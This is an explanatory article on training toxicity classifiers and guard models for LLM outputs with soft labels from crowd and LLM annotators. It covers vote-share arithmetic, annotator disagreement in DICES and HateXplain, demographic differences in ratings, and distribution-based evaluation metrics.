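# Soft labels from crowds and LLM annotators for classifying toxic LLM outputs

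## Toxicity labels, disagreement and soft labels

A toxicity classifier is a model that estimates whether a text is toxic. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, use these classifiers to clean an LLM's training text and to grade its outputs. A classifier that sits between an LLM and its users and screens prompts or responses is called a guard model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents one such model, reports that the practical difficulty is catching more harmful prompts without rejecting harmless ones, and that a model that relies on keywords will reject many harmless prompts.

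For most of the past decade, the standard tool for measuring toxicity was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a short text from 0 to 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate LLMs and 29 that used it to filter LLM training data. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Training a replacement requires labeled texts, and labeling them requires a definition of toxicity.

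The field has at least two definitions of toxicity. For website comments, researchers mostly follow Jigsaw. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would drive someone out of the conversation. That covers insults and hate. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which builds a classifier for chatbot data, uses 14 classes of harm from OpenAI's 2023 usage policy. Hate and harassment make up one class, and others cover malware, fraud, invasions of privacy and tailored financial advice. A polite explanation of how to write malware is toxic under this definition but not under the one for comments.

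### Who supplies the labels

An annotator assigns labels to texts, and for a long time annotators were people on crowdsourcing platforms. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard practice, in which several annotators label each text and researchers take the majority's answer, hoping it is correct. Civil Comments, a public corpus of this kind, holds about 1.8 million comments that readers posted on English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Borkan and colleagues released the crowd labels. Usually up to ten annotators, but sometimes more, rated each comment as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) points out that they did not see the comment it replied to.

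Researchers now also prompt LLMs to label texts, in place of people or alongside them. These LLMs are called LLM annotators. For the guard model in *DT-Guard* (2026), researchers pooled 1,918,565 prompts and responses from safety datasets with conflicting label schemes and used the LLM GLM-5.1 to relabel them. They kept samples whose new safety label matched the old one and handled mismatches through voting and expert checks. In *GLiGuard* (2026), people supplied the safe and unsafe labels, and GPT-4.1 added the category of harm. Cheng and colleagues collected six labels for each text, three from people whom a security company recruited and trained, and three from the LLMs GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.

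One of their texts shows how such annotators disagree. A user asks a chatbot for the website of the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach only through special software. The chatbot explains that anonymous networks such as Tor provide access, warns that going there is risky and may expose the user to crime, and advises caution. A human annotator labelled this reply toxic because it tells the user how to get in. An LLM annotator labelled it not toxic, on the grounds that it informs and warns, and contains no harassment, threat or violence.

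Cheng and colleagues treat "toxic" as the correct answer, though a reader could reasonably be unsure. The instructions may explain some of the disagreement. The security company briefed its human annotators on every class of harm and showed them examples, while the LLM annotators had to judge whether the response is toxic from a prompt that never defines the word. An LLM that applies an everyday sense of "toxic" will look for abuse, and this reply contains none.

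### From votes to a soft label

Suppose all six annotators vote on the dark web reply, four for "toxic" and two for "not toxic". Each vote is a hard label, meaning a single class. Aggregation is any rule that turns the six votes into one label for the text. The most common rule is the majority vote, which here yields the hard label "toxic". The vote share is the fraction of annotators who chose a class, which is 4/6, or 0.67, for "toxic". A soft label gives a probability for every class, such as 0.67 for "toxic" and 0.33 for "not toxic". Vote shares are the simplest soft labels. A rule that gives some annotators more weight than others will produce different probabilities from the same votes.

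A majority vote gives a 4 to 2 split the same label as a unanimous 6 to 0. Researchers often discard this difference even when their data includes it. Civil Comments stores the proportion of annotators who called a comment toxic, but *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) begins its analysis by converting these proportions into majority labels. A dataset with one annotator per text contains even less information, because it can't show disagreement at all. If one of the six annotators were picked at random to label the dark web reply, the label would be "not toxic" a third of the time, even though four of the other five considered the reply toxic.

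### Training on a soft label

Classifiers already output probabilities, so they can learn from a soft label directly. Training requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the target, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. Write p for the target probability of "toxic" and q for the classifier's output. Then

L(q) = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

With the majority label, p is 1, the second term drops out, and the loss is −ln q. It keeps falling for as long as q rises. With the vote share, p is 0.67 and both terms count. For the dark web reply the two targets give these losses:

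| Classifier's output for "toxic" | Loss, majority label as target | Loss, vote share as target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.67 | 0.405 | 0.637 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.685 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.838 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.542 |

The slope of the loss is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is zero only where the output q equals the target p. The loss against the vote share is therefore lowest at an output of 0.67, while the majority label pushes the output towards 1. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) gives the gradient with respect to the raw score, which the classifier turns into a probability, as output minus target. If the classifier currently outputs 0.90 for this text, the gradient against the vote share is 0.23, so training lowers the score. Against the majority label from the same six votes, the gradient is −0.10, so training raises the score.

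Even when the output matches the votes exactly, the loss is 0.637, because the annotators disagree. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) splits the cross-entropy into the entropy of the votes, which no classifier can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the output is from the votes and is zero when they match. At an output of 0.90, the divergence is about 0.20.

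They also tested soft labels on three datasets, which cover logical inference, politeness and hard-to-classify photographs. Compared with majority labels, soft labels cut the divergence from the human votes by 13%, 16% and 32% respectively. Their abstract gives 32% as the average, but their results table supports that figure only for the photographs. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the inference data and did not change significantly on the other two datasets. None of the three datasets measures toxicity, though politeness is closely related.

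A classifier can be trained on the individual votes instead of the fraction that are "toxic". With four votes for "toxic" and two for "not toxic", averaging the losses for the six votes gives the same formula as using the fraction. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that drawing one vote at random on each pass through the data also gives the same loss in expectation. The votes need to be redrawn during training. In their experiments on photographs, the loss against the full set of human votes was 0.50 when they drew a new vote on every pass and 0.67 when they kept each drawn vote for 50 passes. Training on a dataset with a single label per text is like drawing one vote for each text and never redrawing it.

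Soft labels from only a few votes are also crude estimates. In the same experiments, soft labels from five votes per photograph gave a loss of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for all the votes. If six annotators are a random sample of a larger group and four of them call a reply toxic, the 95% confidence interval for the share of that group who would call it toxic is about 30% to 90%.

### Two readings of 0.67

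So far we have treated 0.67 as a target without saying what it is a probability of. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers read a classifier's probabilities in two ways, often without noticing, and soft labels are open to the same ambiguity.

On the one-truth reading, the dark web reply either is toxic or is not, and 0.67 measures uncertainty about which. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces this older view to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene that estimates a hidden true label for each item and each annotator's error rates. Cheng and colleagues share the view, assuming that every text has a correct label and that at least one annotator found it.

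On the population reading, 0.67 is the share of some population that would call the reply toxic, and there is no separate true label behind the votes. Singh and colleagues argue for this view wherever annotators have legitimate grounds to differ. They call the distribution of votes the correct target for learning, while others consider it a noisy estimate of the target.

The readings disagree about what to do with the 4 to 2 split. Take the one-truth reading first, and suppose that each annotator is right 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that toxic and non-toxic replies are equally common. Each vote for "toxic" then multiplies the odds by 4, and each vote against divides them by 4. Four votes for and two against leave odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Now suppose that the four are right only 60% of the time and the two dissenters 95%. The same split now yields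 about 0.01. On this reading the plain vote share is rarely the right soft label, and annotators deserve weight in proportion to their reliability. (Errors are seldom independent, either. Cheng and colleagues name GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo as a pair whose labels are not.)

On the population reading, a person in the minority has made no mistake, so there is no reason to discount their vote. It does matter whom each annotator represents. An LLM is not a member of the public, so its vote is useful only as a guess at what people would answer. If the four votes for "toxic" came from all three people and one LLM, the people were unanimous and 0.67 is too low. As votes are added, enough independent evidence should push the probability towards 0 or 1 under the one-truth reading, but under the population reading it may settle at 0.67.

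The two readings also call for different tests of a classifier. Under the one-truth reading, researchers compare its outputs with clean labels, a small set that has been checked and is treated as correct, and test whether its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Under the population reading, the output for each reply should match the share of people who would call that reply toxic. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.67 for each of 100 replies. If 67 of them are toxic according to the clean labels, it is calibrated. But if everyone agrees that those 67 are toxic and the other 33 are harmless, it has misjudged the population's view of every reply. If instead two thirds of people would call each reply toxic, its outputs match the population's view, but under majority labels all 100 replies would count as toxic and the classifier would appear badly underconfident.

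*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects to measures of this kind because a good match with the population does not settle what to do with a reply. A guard model still has to block the dark web reply or let it through. Some scores between 0 and 1 also support neither of the two readings. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores match neither annotator agreement nor the prevalence of toxic text, since Jigsaw normalised them against an artificial mix, half toxic and half not. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that eight readers in ten would object.

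There is evidence that disagreement about toxicity comes from both annotator error and differences of opinion. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks, which looks like error. They also cite work in which judgements of toxicity vary with annotators' political and racial attitudes, and more careful annotation would not remove that variation. Six votes on one reply are not enough to tell the two apart. Zhang and colleagues propose treating disagreement as noise to remove if it shrinks when annotators get more context, expertise or time, and keeping what remains as a difference of opinion.

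How to interpret disagreement also depends on what the annotators were asked. Baan and colleagues cite Röttger and colleagues' distinction between annotation that invites people to describe their own beliefs and annotation that prescribes one belief for everyone to apply. If a chatbot's operator has a written labelling rule about directions to the dark web, the reply either breaks that rule or doesn't, and a dissenting annotator has misapplied it. If annotators are asked whether a comment would drive readers away and two-thirds say yes, that share may be the whole answer.

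### What average loss hides

Whichever label they use, researchers usually train a classifier to minimise its average loss over all the training texts. Every text counts equally, so a rare kind of text has little influence on the trained classifier.

This allows a classifier to learn spurious correlations, patterns that go with a label in the training data without being a reason for it. In the chatbot data of Cheng and colleagues, 81% of the non-toxic responses contain "I'm sorry" and 82% contain "I cannot". A classifier can lower its average loss considerably by treating such phrases as a sign of harmlessness. It will then tend to classify the dark web reply as non-toxic, because that reply contains the similarly polite phrase "I must remind you that". In comment data, classifiers often make the opposite error and treat harmless words as a sign of toxicity. Borkan and colleagues tested an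 early version of Perspective on simple artificial sentences. When they paired a harmless sentence containing the word "homosexual" with a toxic sentence from the rest of the set, the toxic one got the higher score only 43% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. With a later version, for which Jigsaw had added training data to break the association, the figure was 91%.

Worst-group accuracy reveals such failures. Researchers divide the test texts into groups, measure accuracy in each and report the lowest figure. Suppose 3% of a test set consists of toxic replies that come with polite warnings, and the rest are ordinary replies. A classifier that is right on 40% of the toxic replies and 95% of the ordinary ones has a worst-group accuracy of 40%, although its overall accuracy is 93%.

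Soft labels alone do not fix this, because annotators can be misled by the same phrases. If the warnings swayed two of the three LLM annotators on the dark web reply, its soft label of 0.67 already reflects the spurious correlation. Cheng and colleagues therefore learn weights for the annotators' votes that help the worst-performing group. They define groups by a text's topic and its correct label, so their measure of success assumes that each text has one correct label.

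## How over a hundred people rated the safety of the same chatbot replies

Six votes on the dark web reply are too few to tell annotator error from a difference of opinion. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduces a collection with far more votes per reply. DICES, short for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, contains 1,340 conversations with a chatbot, and at least 60 people rated each one for safety. According to the paper, most annotation tasks use three to five raters.

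DICES takes its two samples from about 8,000 adversarial conversations that an earlier Google project collected. The project asked people to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe answer within five turns, so unsafe replies are probably more common in DICES than in everyday chatbot use.

For the larger sample, DICES-990, the researchers recruited 173 annotators, 93 in India and 80 in the United States. Each rated part of the sample, so every conversation received about 70 ratings. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) later used these ratings to test whether LLMs can predict a group's answers. For DICES-350, 123 annotators in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, which combined three generations with four ethnic categories. They later removed 19 people for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation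 the same label. The remaining 104 annotators were 57 women and 47 men. By ethnicity, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Ages were less even, with 49 annotators in the youngest generation, Gen Z.

### What counted as unsafe

Annotators judged the chatbot's last reply. In DICES-350 they answered 16 safety questions about it, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand or a celebrity. They answered each question "yes", "no" or "unsure". A single "yes" made the annotator's overall rating "unsafe". Without a "yes", at least one "unsure" made it "unsure". "Unsafe" is broader than "toxic" in either of the senses defined earlier, because a friendly reply that promotes a brand can be rated "unsafe".

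This rule can produce many unsafe ratings even when annotators rarely answer "yes" to any given question. If an annotator answered "yes" to each question 2.5% of the time, independently of the other answers, the chance of at least one "yes" in 16 questions would be 1 − 0.975¹⁶, or 33%. The share of unsafe ratings in DICES-350 was also 33%, while just over 60% of the 36,400 overall ratings were "safe" and 6% "unsure". Real answers are not independent, so the true rate per question is probably higher than 2.5%, but the 33% still doesn't mean that a third of annotators strongly objected to each reply.

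A trust and safety expert at Google also labelled every conversation in DICES-350, and five more experts checked the labels. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Random slips mostly cancel out in a majority vote of 104 people, so the lopsided split suggests that the experts and the crowd used different standards. On the one-truth reading, if the expert labels are the clean labels, the crowd missed unsafe replies in 30% of conversations. On the population reading, the experts are stricter than the annotators they write guidelines for.

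### One reply, 104 verdicts

In one of the conversations, the user writes "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot answers "Great! I will be here when you return!" *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 annotators (59%) called this reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White annotators. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject.

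The difference is plausible, but this one reply is weak evidence for it. Groups of 25 and 23 people would differ by this much through chance alone about one time in 40. The 350 conversations available to choose from would probably include several gaps this large even if ethnicity made no difference.

### How extra votes help, and what they hide

Chance also affects which label a reply gets. If 30% of people would call a reply unsafe, an annotator picked at random has a 30% chance of calling it unsafe. A majority of three calls it unsafe when at least two choose that label, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. The table extends this to larger groups and adds the standard deviation of the share of "unsafe" votes, which measures how far that share typically lands from 0.30.

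| Annotators | Chance of the majority label "unsafe" | Standard deviation of the vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 16.3% | 0.20 |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 0.05 |

More votes make both the majority label and the vote share more stable. But if 30% of raters call a reply unsafe, the majority label settles on "not unsafe" and their votes are lost from the data, while the vote share settles on 0.30.

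Single-annotator labels do worst. If a different random annotator labeled each of ten replies like this one, about three would be labeled "unsafe" and seven "not unsafe", and a classifier would be trained on a difference that does not exist. If the same person labels the whole dataset, the labels will be more consistent, but they will reflect that person's strictness, which collecting more replies will not average out.

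When opinion is closer to even, the majority vote of a few raters is only slightly more reliable than one person's rating. For the lynching reply, where the vote share is 0.59, a random group of three would choose the majority label, "unsafe", 63% of the time, and a group of five would choose it 66% of the time. A team of the usual size would therefore disagree with the full group about one time in three.

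Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues (2018), in *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*, examined how well the majority vote represents individual annotators. They used 159,686 comments from Wikipedia discussions, with ten labels each. After they removed 50 likely spammers, only 0.09% of annotators, about four people, agreed with the majority every time. Complete agreement would be rare even if annotators usually sided with the majority, because the average annotator labelled roughly 370 comments. Someone who agrees with the majority 98% of the time would have less than one chance in a thousand of agreeing on all 370. Their classifier results are more informative. On a version of the data with more contested comments, a classifier trained on majority labels was right 76% of the time when tested against majority labels and 70% when tested against individual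 annotators' labels.

### When the pool is lopsided

So far the arithmetic has assumed that annotators are a random sample of the people whose opinion matters. Suppose the public consists of two equally large groups, and group A calls a reply unsafe at a rate of 0.2 and group B at a rate of 0.6. The public's rate is 0.40, but if 80% of the annotators come from group A, the expected vote share is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28.

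Hiring more people from the same pool can make a researcher more confident in a wrong answer. With ten annotators, the 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points, so a careful researcher would not rule out the correct answer, 0.40. With 1,000 annotators, the margin is about 3 points, and the researcher would confidently rule it out.

Weighting the votes can correct this. If each vote from group A counts 0.625 and each vote from group B counts 2.5, the two groups contribute equally and the expected share is 0.40 again. Researchers can only do this if they have recorded each rater's group and decided whose opinion the soft label should represent.

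Such a shift can also flip a majority label. The rates for the lynching reply were 36% among White annotators and 70% among Black annotators. If we take these at face value, a large pool that is 80% White and 20% Black would give a vote share of 0.43, and an evenly split pool would give 0.53. DICES-350 has similar numbers of annotators from four ethnic groups and many young annotators, so its vote share of 0.59 is not an estimate for the American public.

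### Differences by gender, age, ethnicity and country

Homan and colleagues analysed the ratings of 252 annotators across all 1,340 conversations to find out which groups differ. Their multilevel regression gives every annotator and every conversation a separate baseline, which keeps one very strict annotator or one very offensive reply from being mistaken for a group difference.

Ethnicity alone made no clear difference in most groups. For gender alone, the model estimated an 89% probability that men and women differ at all and a 38% probability that the difference is large. Combinations of ethnicity and gender mattered more. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a reply unsafe. South Asian women were less likely than both White men and White women to call a reply safe.

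Age had a strong effect by itself, and younger annotators gave more unsafe ratings. The paper's figure and discussion both show unsafe ratings falling with age, although two sentences in its results state the opposite, that older annotators gave fewer safe ratings. The lynching reply was an exception, since 55% of Gen Z annotators called it unsafe, compared with 67% of those in Gen X or older.

Severity also affected some groups' ratings more than others'. The estimated chance of an unsafe rating was higher for conversations that experts considered extreme than for those they considered benign, by 11 percentage points among White annotators and by 33 points (from 20% to 53%) among Indigenous annotators. Only ten annotators were Indigenous, so the second estimate needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

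The effect of country is harder to isolate. DICES-990 has annotators in both India and the United States, but the regression has no term for country, so its estimates for South Asian annotators may partly reflect where they live. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence on location because it also studies a separate dataset, in which 4,309 annotators from 21 countries rated social media comments for offensiveness. In six of eight world regions, annotators agreed significantly more with people from their own region than with outsiders. The exceptions were the regions centred on India and China.

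Older data on Wikipedia comments shows similar gaps. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, compared groups of annotators on comments that both groups had labelled:

| Trait | Group with the lower toxic rate | Group with the higher toxic rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men, 12.1% | Women, 16.4% |
| Age | Under 30, 12.5% | Over 30, 15.1% |
| Education | Bachelor's degree or above, 12.6% | Below bachelor's degree, 15.2% |
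| English | Non-native speakers, 11.8% | Native speakers, 16.9% |

Liu and colleagues found that age, gender and language had significant effects on annotators' error rates, but education did not. The age difference was the opposite of the one in DICES, so researchers cannot measure how strict young people are on one task and use that to correct their ratings on another. *Whose View of Safety?*, a study of AI-generated images, also finds that demographic differences in perceived harm depend on context.

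Aroyo and colleagues call such gaps diversity and want to preserve them, while Liu and colleagues call them bias and build a model that corrects for them to estimate a single true label. Liu and colleagues have no true labels to measure the bias against, so they use the majority vote in their test. A smaller group whose members agree with each other but not with the majority will then look inaccurate simply because it is outnumbered.

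### Attitudes, dialect and professional judgement

Demographic groups are rough stand-ins for people's beliefs and experiences. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured beliefs directly by asking 641 Americans about their attitudes after they had rated 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords.

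Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive (correlation −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). Squaring these correlations shows that the scale accounts statistically for about 26% of the variation between annotators in offensiveness ratings and 33% in racism ratings. The annotators' race mattered much less. Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and White annotators 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

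Conservative annotators rated the anti-Black posts as less toxic than liberals did, and the posts in African American English as more toxic. A pool with too many conservatives would therefore skew the labels for these two kinds of text in opposite directions, which researchers could not correct by raising or lowering all the scores. This study used only 15 hand-picked posts, but a second study with 571 posts and six annotators per post also linked racist beliefs to lower toxicity ratings for anti-Black posts. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, so an automatic score that looks neutral can reproduce one group's opinion.

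*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether annotators' identity affects how they label toxicity. The researchers recruited a pool of African American annotators, a pool of LGBTQ annotators and a control pool of people who identified as neither. All three pools labelled the same sample of Civil Comments, which contained many references to these groups. Every annotator had to score at least 75% on the same screening test, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for differences between the pools. The researchers left ambiguous comments about the two identities out of the test to avoid teaching annotators a correct way to label them. Identity was a statistically significant factor in how annotators labelled the sample.

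Professional training does not remove systematic disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score the same 360 LLM replies to invented mental-health messages, using a shared rubric with eight factors. Their reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that the paper treats as the minimum acceptable level. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong label may do the most damage.

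Some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that a larger pool would not resolve such differences. More psychiatrists would give a more precise average score, but that average would depend on how many from each school of thought the researchers hired, as with groups A and B. Three people are too few to show how common each approach is among psychiatrists, but their disagreement shows that one expert's label may reflect a school of thought. This is a problem for anyone who treats expert labels as clean labels.

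### Why identity predicts one person's label poorly

Groups can differ on average even when their members disagree widely with one another. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured agreement in DICES-350 with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Within the groups they examined, alpha ranged from 0.07 among Asian women to 0.24 among Latina women. They caution that alpha may understate agreement here, because it corrects for "safe" being twice as common as "unsafe", and other measures gave much higher agreement. But alpha between each group and everyone else was similar, from 0.13 to 0.20, so people were often about as likely to agree with outsiders as with their own group.

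The researchers repeatedly shuffled the annotators' demographic profiles and recalculated the group differences to see which ones chance could explain. Neither age nor gender alone showed a difference beyond what chance could explain. This is compatible with the strong age effect in the regression, because young people can be stricter on average without agreeing on which replies are unsafe. White men stood out most, though there were only nine of them. Their agreement with each other was 26% higher than their agreement with other annotators, largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

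Knowing an annotator's group helps little in predicting their individual verdict, even where two groups are far apart, as on the lynching reply. If the race of the 48 Black and White annotators is unknown, the best guess is "unsafe" for everyone, which is right for 25 of them (52%). If their race is known, the best guess is "unsafe" for Black annotators and "not unsafe" for White ones, which is right for 32 (67%). Women called 16.4% of the Wikipedia comments toxic and men 12.1%, so the best guess without reading a comment is "not toxic" whatever the annotator's gender.

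Recruiting one person from each group is therefore a poor substitute for a large, balanced pool. If researchers had asked one random White annotator and one random Black annotator about the lynching reply, there would have been only a 45% chance that both gave their own group's majority verdict.

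## Training on vote shares instead of majority votes in HateXplain

Few training sets have close to the 104 votes per reply of DICES-350, and HateXplain, a standard dataset for hate speech research, has only three per post. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected its 20,148 posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from the social network Gab, by searching for words from lists of offensive terms. People, not LLMs, wrote the posts, so the results below are evidence about how training on vote shares works, and only indirect evidence about chatbot replies.

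After a pilot, Mathew and colleagues picked 253 of 621 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers as annotators. Three of them labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words behind any label other than normal. By majority vote, 5,935 posts are hate speech, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal. The remaining 919 received three different labels and were left out of the analysis. One post calls people who favour illegal immigration and Muslim refugees idiots. Two annotators labelled it hate speech and the third offensive, so its vote shares are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

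### Three classifiers from the same votes

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) lists examples of training on vote distributions going back to 2014. In *Beyond Black & White* (2021), Fornaciari, Uma and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the distribution as a second task alongside the usual single label. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran instead had the classifier predict each annotator's label separately and then combine the predictions.

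Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, compared three ways of training on HateXplain. All three classifiers start from BERT, a small language model that researchers adapt to classification. The first learns the majority labels. The second learns the vote shares by minimising the KL divergence of its output from the votes, which for several classes is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c ln(p_c / q_c)

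where p_c is the share of annotators who chose class c, q_c is the classifier's probability for that class, and the sum runs over the three classes. A class that nobody chose adds nothing. For the post about refugees, an output of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 has a divergence of 0.11, and an output of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has a divergence of 0.43.

The third classifier has 106 output heads on top of one shared BERT, one for each annotator who labeled at least 50 training posts. Each head learns only from its own annotator's labels. At test time the researchers average the probabilities from all 106 heads.

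| Test posts | Majority labels | Vote shares | 106 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Unanimous | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Split | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Split between hate speech and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Split, majority "hate speech" | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Split, majority "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |

The table gives accuracy against the majority vote, and by that measure training on vote shares made no difference. It led by one percentage point on posts where annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", but that is about four of 405 posts and is not statistically significant.

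Some drop in performance from unanimous to split posts is unavoidable. When three annotators split two to one, one of them picked at random matches the majority only 67% of the time, compared with 100% on a unanimous post, which is a drop of 33 points. Muhumuza and colleagues treat the classifiers' 22-point drop as a failure that neither soft labels nor separate heads could repair. The classifiers do fall short of a random annotator on split posts, by about nine points for the first two, but the 22-point drop alone doesn't show that.

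The separate heads did worst on split posts with an "offensive" majority. Judging from the reported figures, their accuracy on split posts with a "normal" majority rose from about 57% to about 71%, so the third classifier seems to have predicted "offensive" less often and both "normal" and "hate speech" more often. Averaging could cause this, because if half the heads favour "hate speech" and half favour "normal", the average gives little weight to "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can obscure minority views that individual heads have learned. Some heads also had only about 50 training posts.

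Confidence in errors did fall. On posts where annotators split between hate speech and offensive, the classifiers' average confidence in a wrong answer was 0.71 with majority labels, 0.65 with vote shares and 0.50 with separate heads. Muhumuza and colleagues call this better calibration. Lower confidence in errors is welcome, but a classifier that was less confident about everything would show it too. Calibration also depends on how confident a classifier is when it is right.

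### Different thresholds or careless votes

Of the 950 split test posts, 42.6% are split between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues describe this as a concentration of disagreement at the boundary where people's values differ. The concentration is modest, since an even spread across the three pairs of classes would put 33% in each. They also found that annotators split on 68% of posts with an "offensive" majority, 51% of those with a "hate speech" majority and 36% of those with a "normal" majority. The order of the classes may explain part of this difference, since "offensive" lies between the other two and can lose votes to both.

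Their evidence against carelessness comes from the highlighted words. They measured the overlap between two annotators' highlights as the number of words both marked divided by the number at least one marked. Among pairs who chose different labels for a post at the hate/offensive boundary, 58% had an overlap of at least 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for these pairs and 0.57 for pairs who agreed on the label, not a significant difference. This fits the idea that annotators notice the same words but have different thresholds for calling a post hateful. But the posts were found by searching for offensive terms, so overlap could also be high among hasty annotators, who would still notice a slur.

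Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on HateXplain that missed the majority label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with a background in hate speech detection reviewed those posts and judged 335 of the labels (56%) problematic. Some posts labeled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and some labeled "hate speech" had no clear target. The reviewers looked only at posts where the classifier and the label disagreed, so 56% is not the error rate of the whole dataset. But the 335 posts are 17% of the test set, enough to obscure small differences in accuracy between training methods.

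### Scoring a distribution

Accuracy against the majority vote depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so it cannot show whether a soft-label classifier has learned the vote shares it was trained on. The table below gives scores for three possible outputs for the post about refugees, with probabilities listed in the order hate speech, offensive, normal.

| Output | Matches majority | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Manhattan distance |
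|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67, 0.33, 0.00 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | Yes | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | No | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

The first two outputs count as equally correct under accuracy, although the second puts nearly all its probability on the majority label despite the annotators' disagreement. The third counts as wrong, although it is closer to the vote shares than the second is by all three distance measures.

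The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. It is symmetric and has an upper limit, whereas the KL divergence becomes infinite if the classifier gives zero probability to a class that someone chose. The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions and runs from 0 to 2. With two classes, it is twice the gap between the predicted and observed shares of either class. Singh and colleagues also correlate the entropy of a classifier's outputs with the entropy of the votes, to see whether its predictions are less certain on texts where annotators disagree.

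These measures have spread partly through Learning with Disagreements, a series of competitions for systems that predict how annotators divide. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its three editions. The 2023 edition covered hate speech, misogyny and offensive language, and scored systems by cross-entropy and by F1, a measure similar to accuracy that relies on majority labels. In 2025 the organisers dropped both, citing research that found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively as a distance. They used the Manhattan distance for unordered classes and the Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale. The Wasserstein distance depends on how much probability must move, and by how many steps, to turn the predicted distribution into the annotators' distribution. On a six-point scale, predicting 5 for a text that everyone rated 6 is therefore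 penalised less than predicting 1. A second task asked systems to predict each annotator's label and scored them by their error rate.

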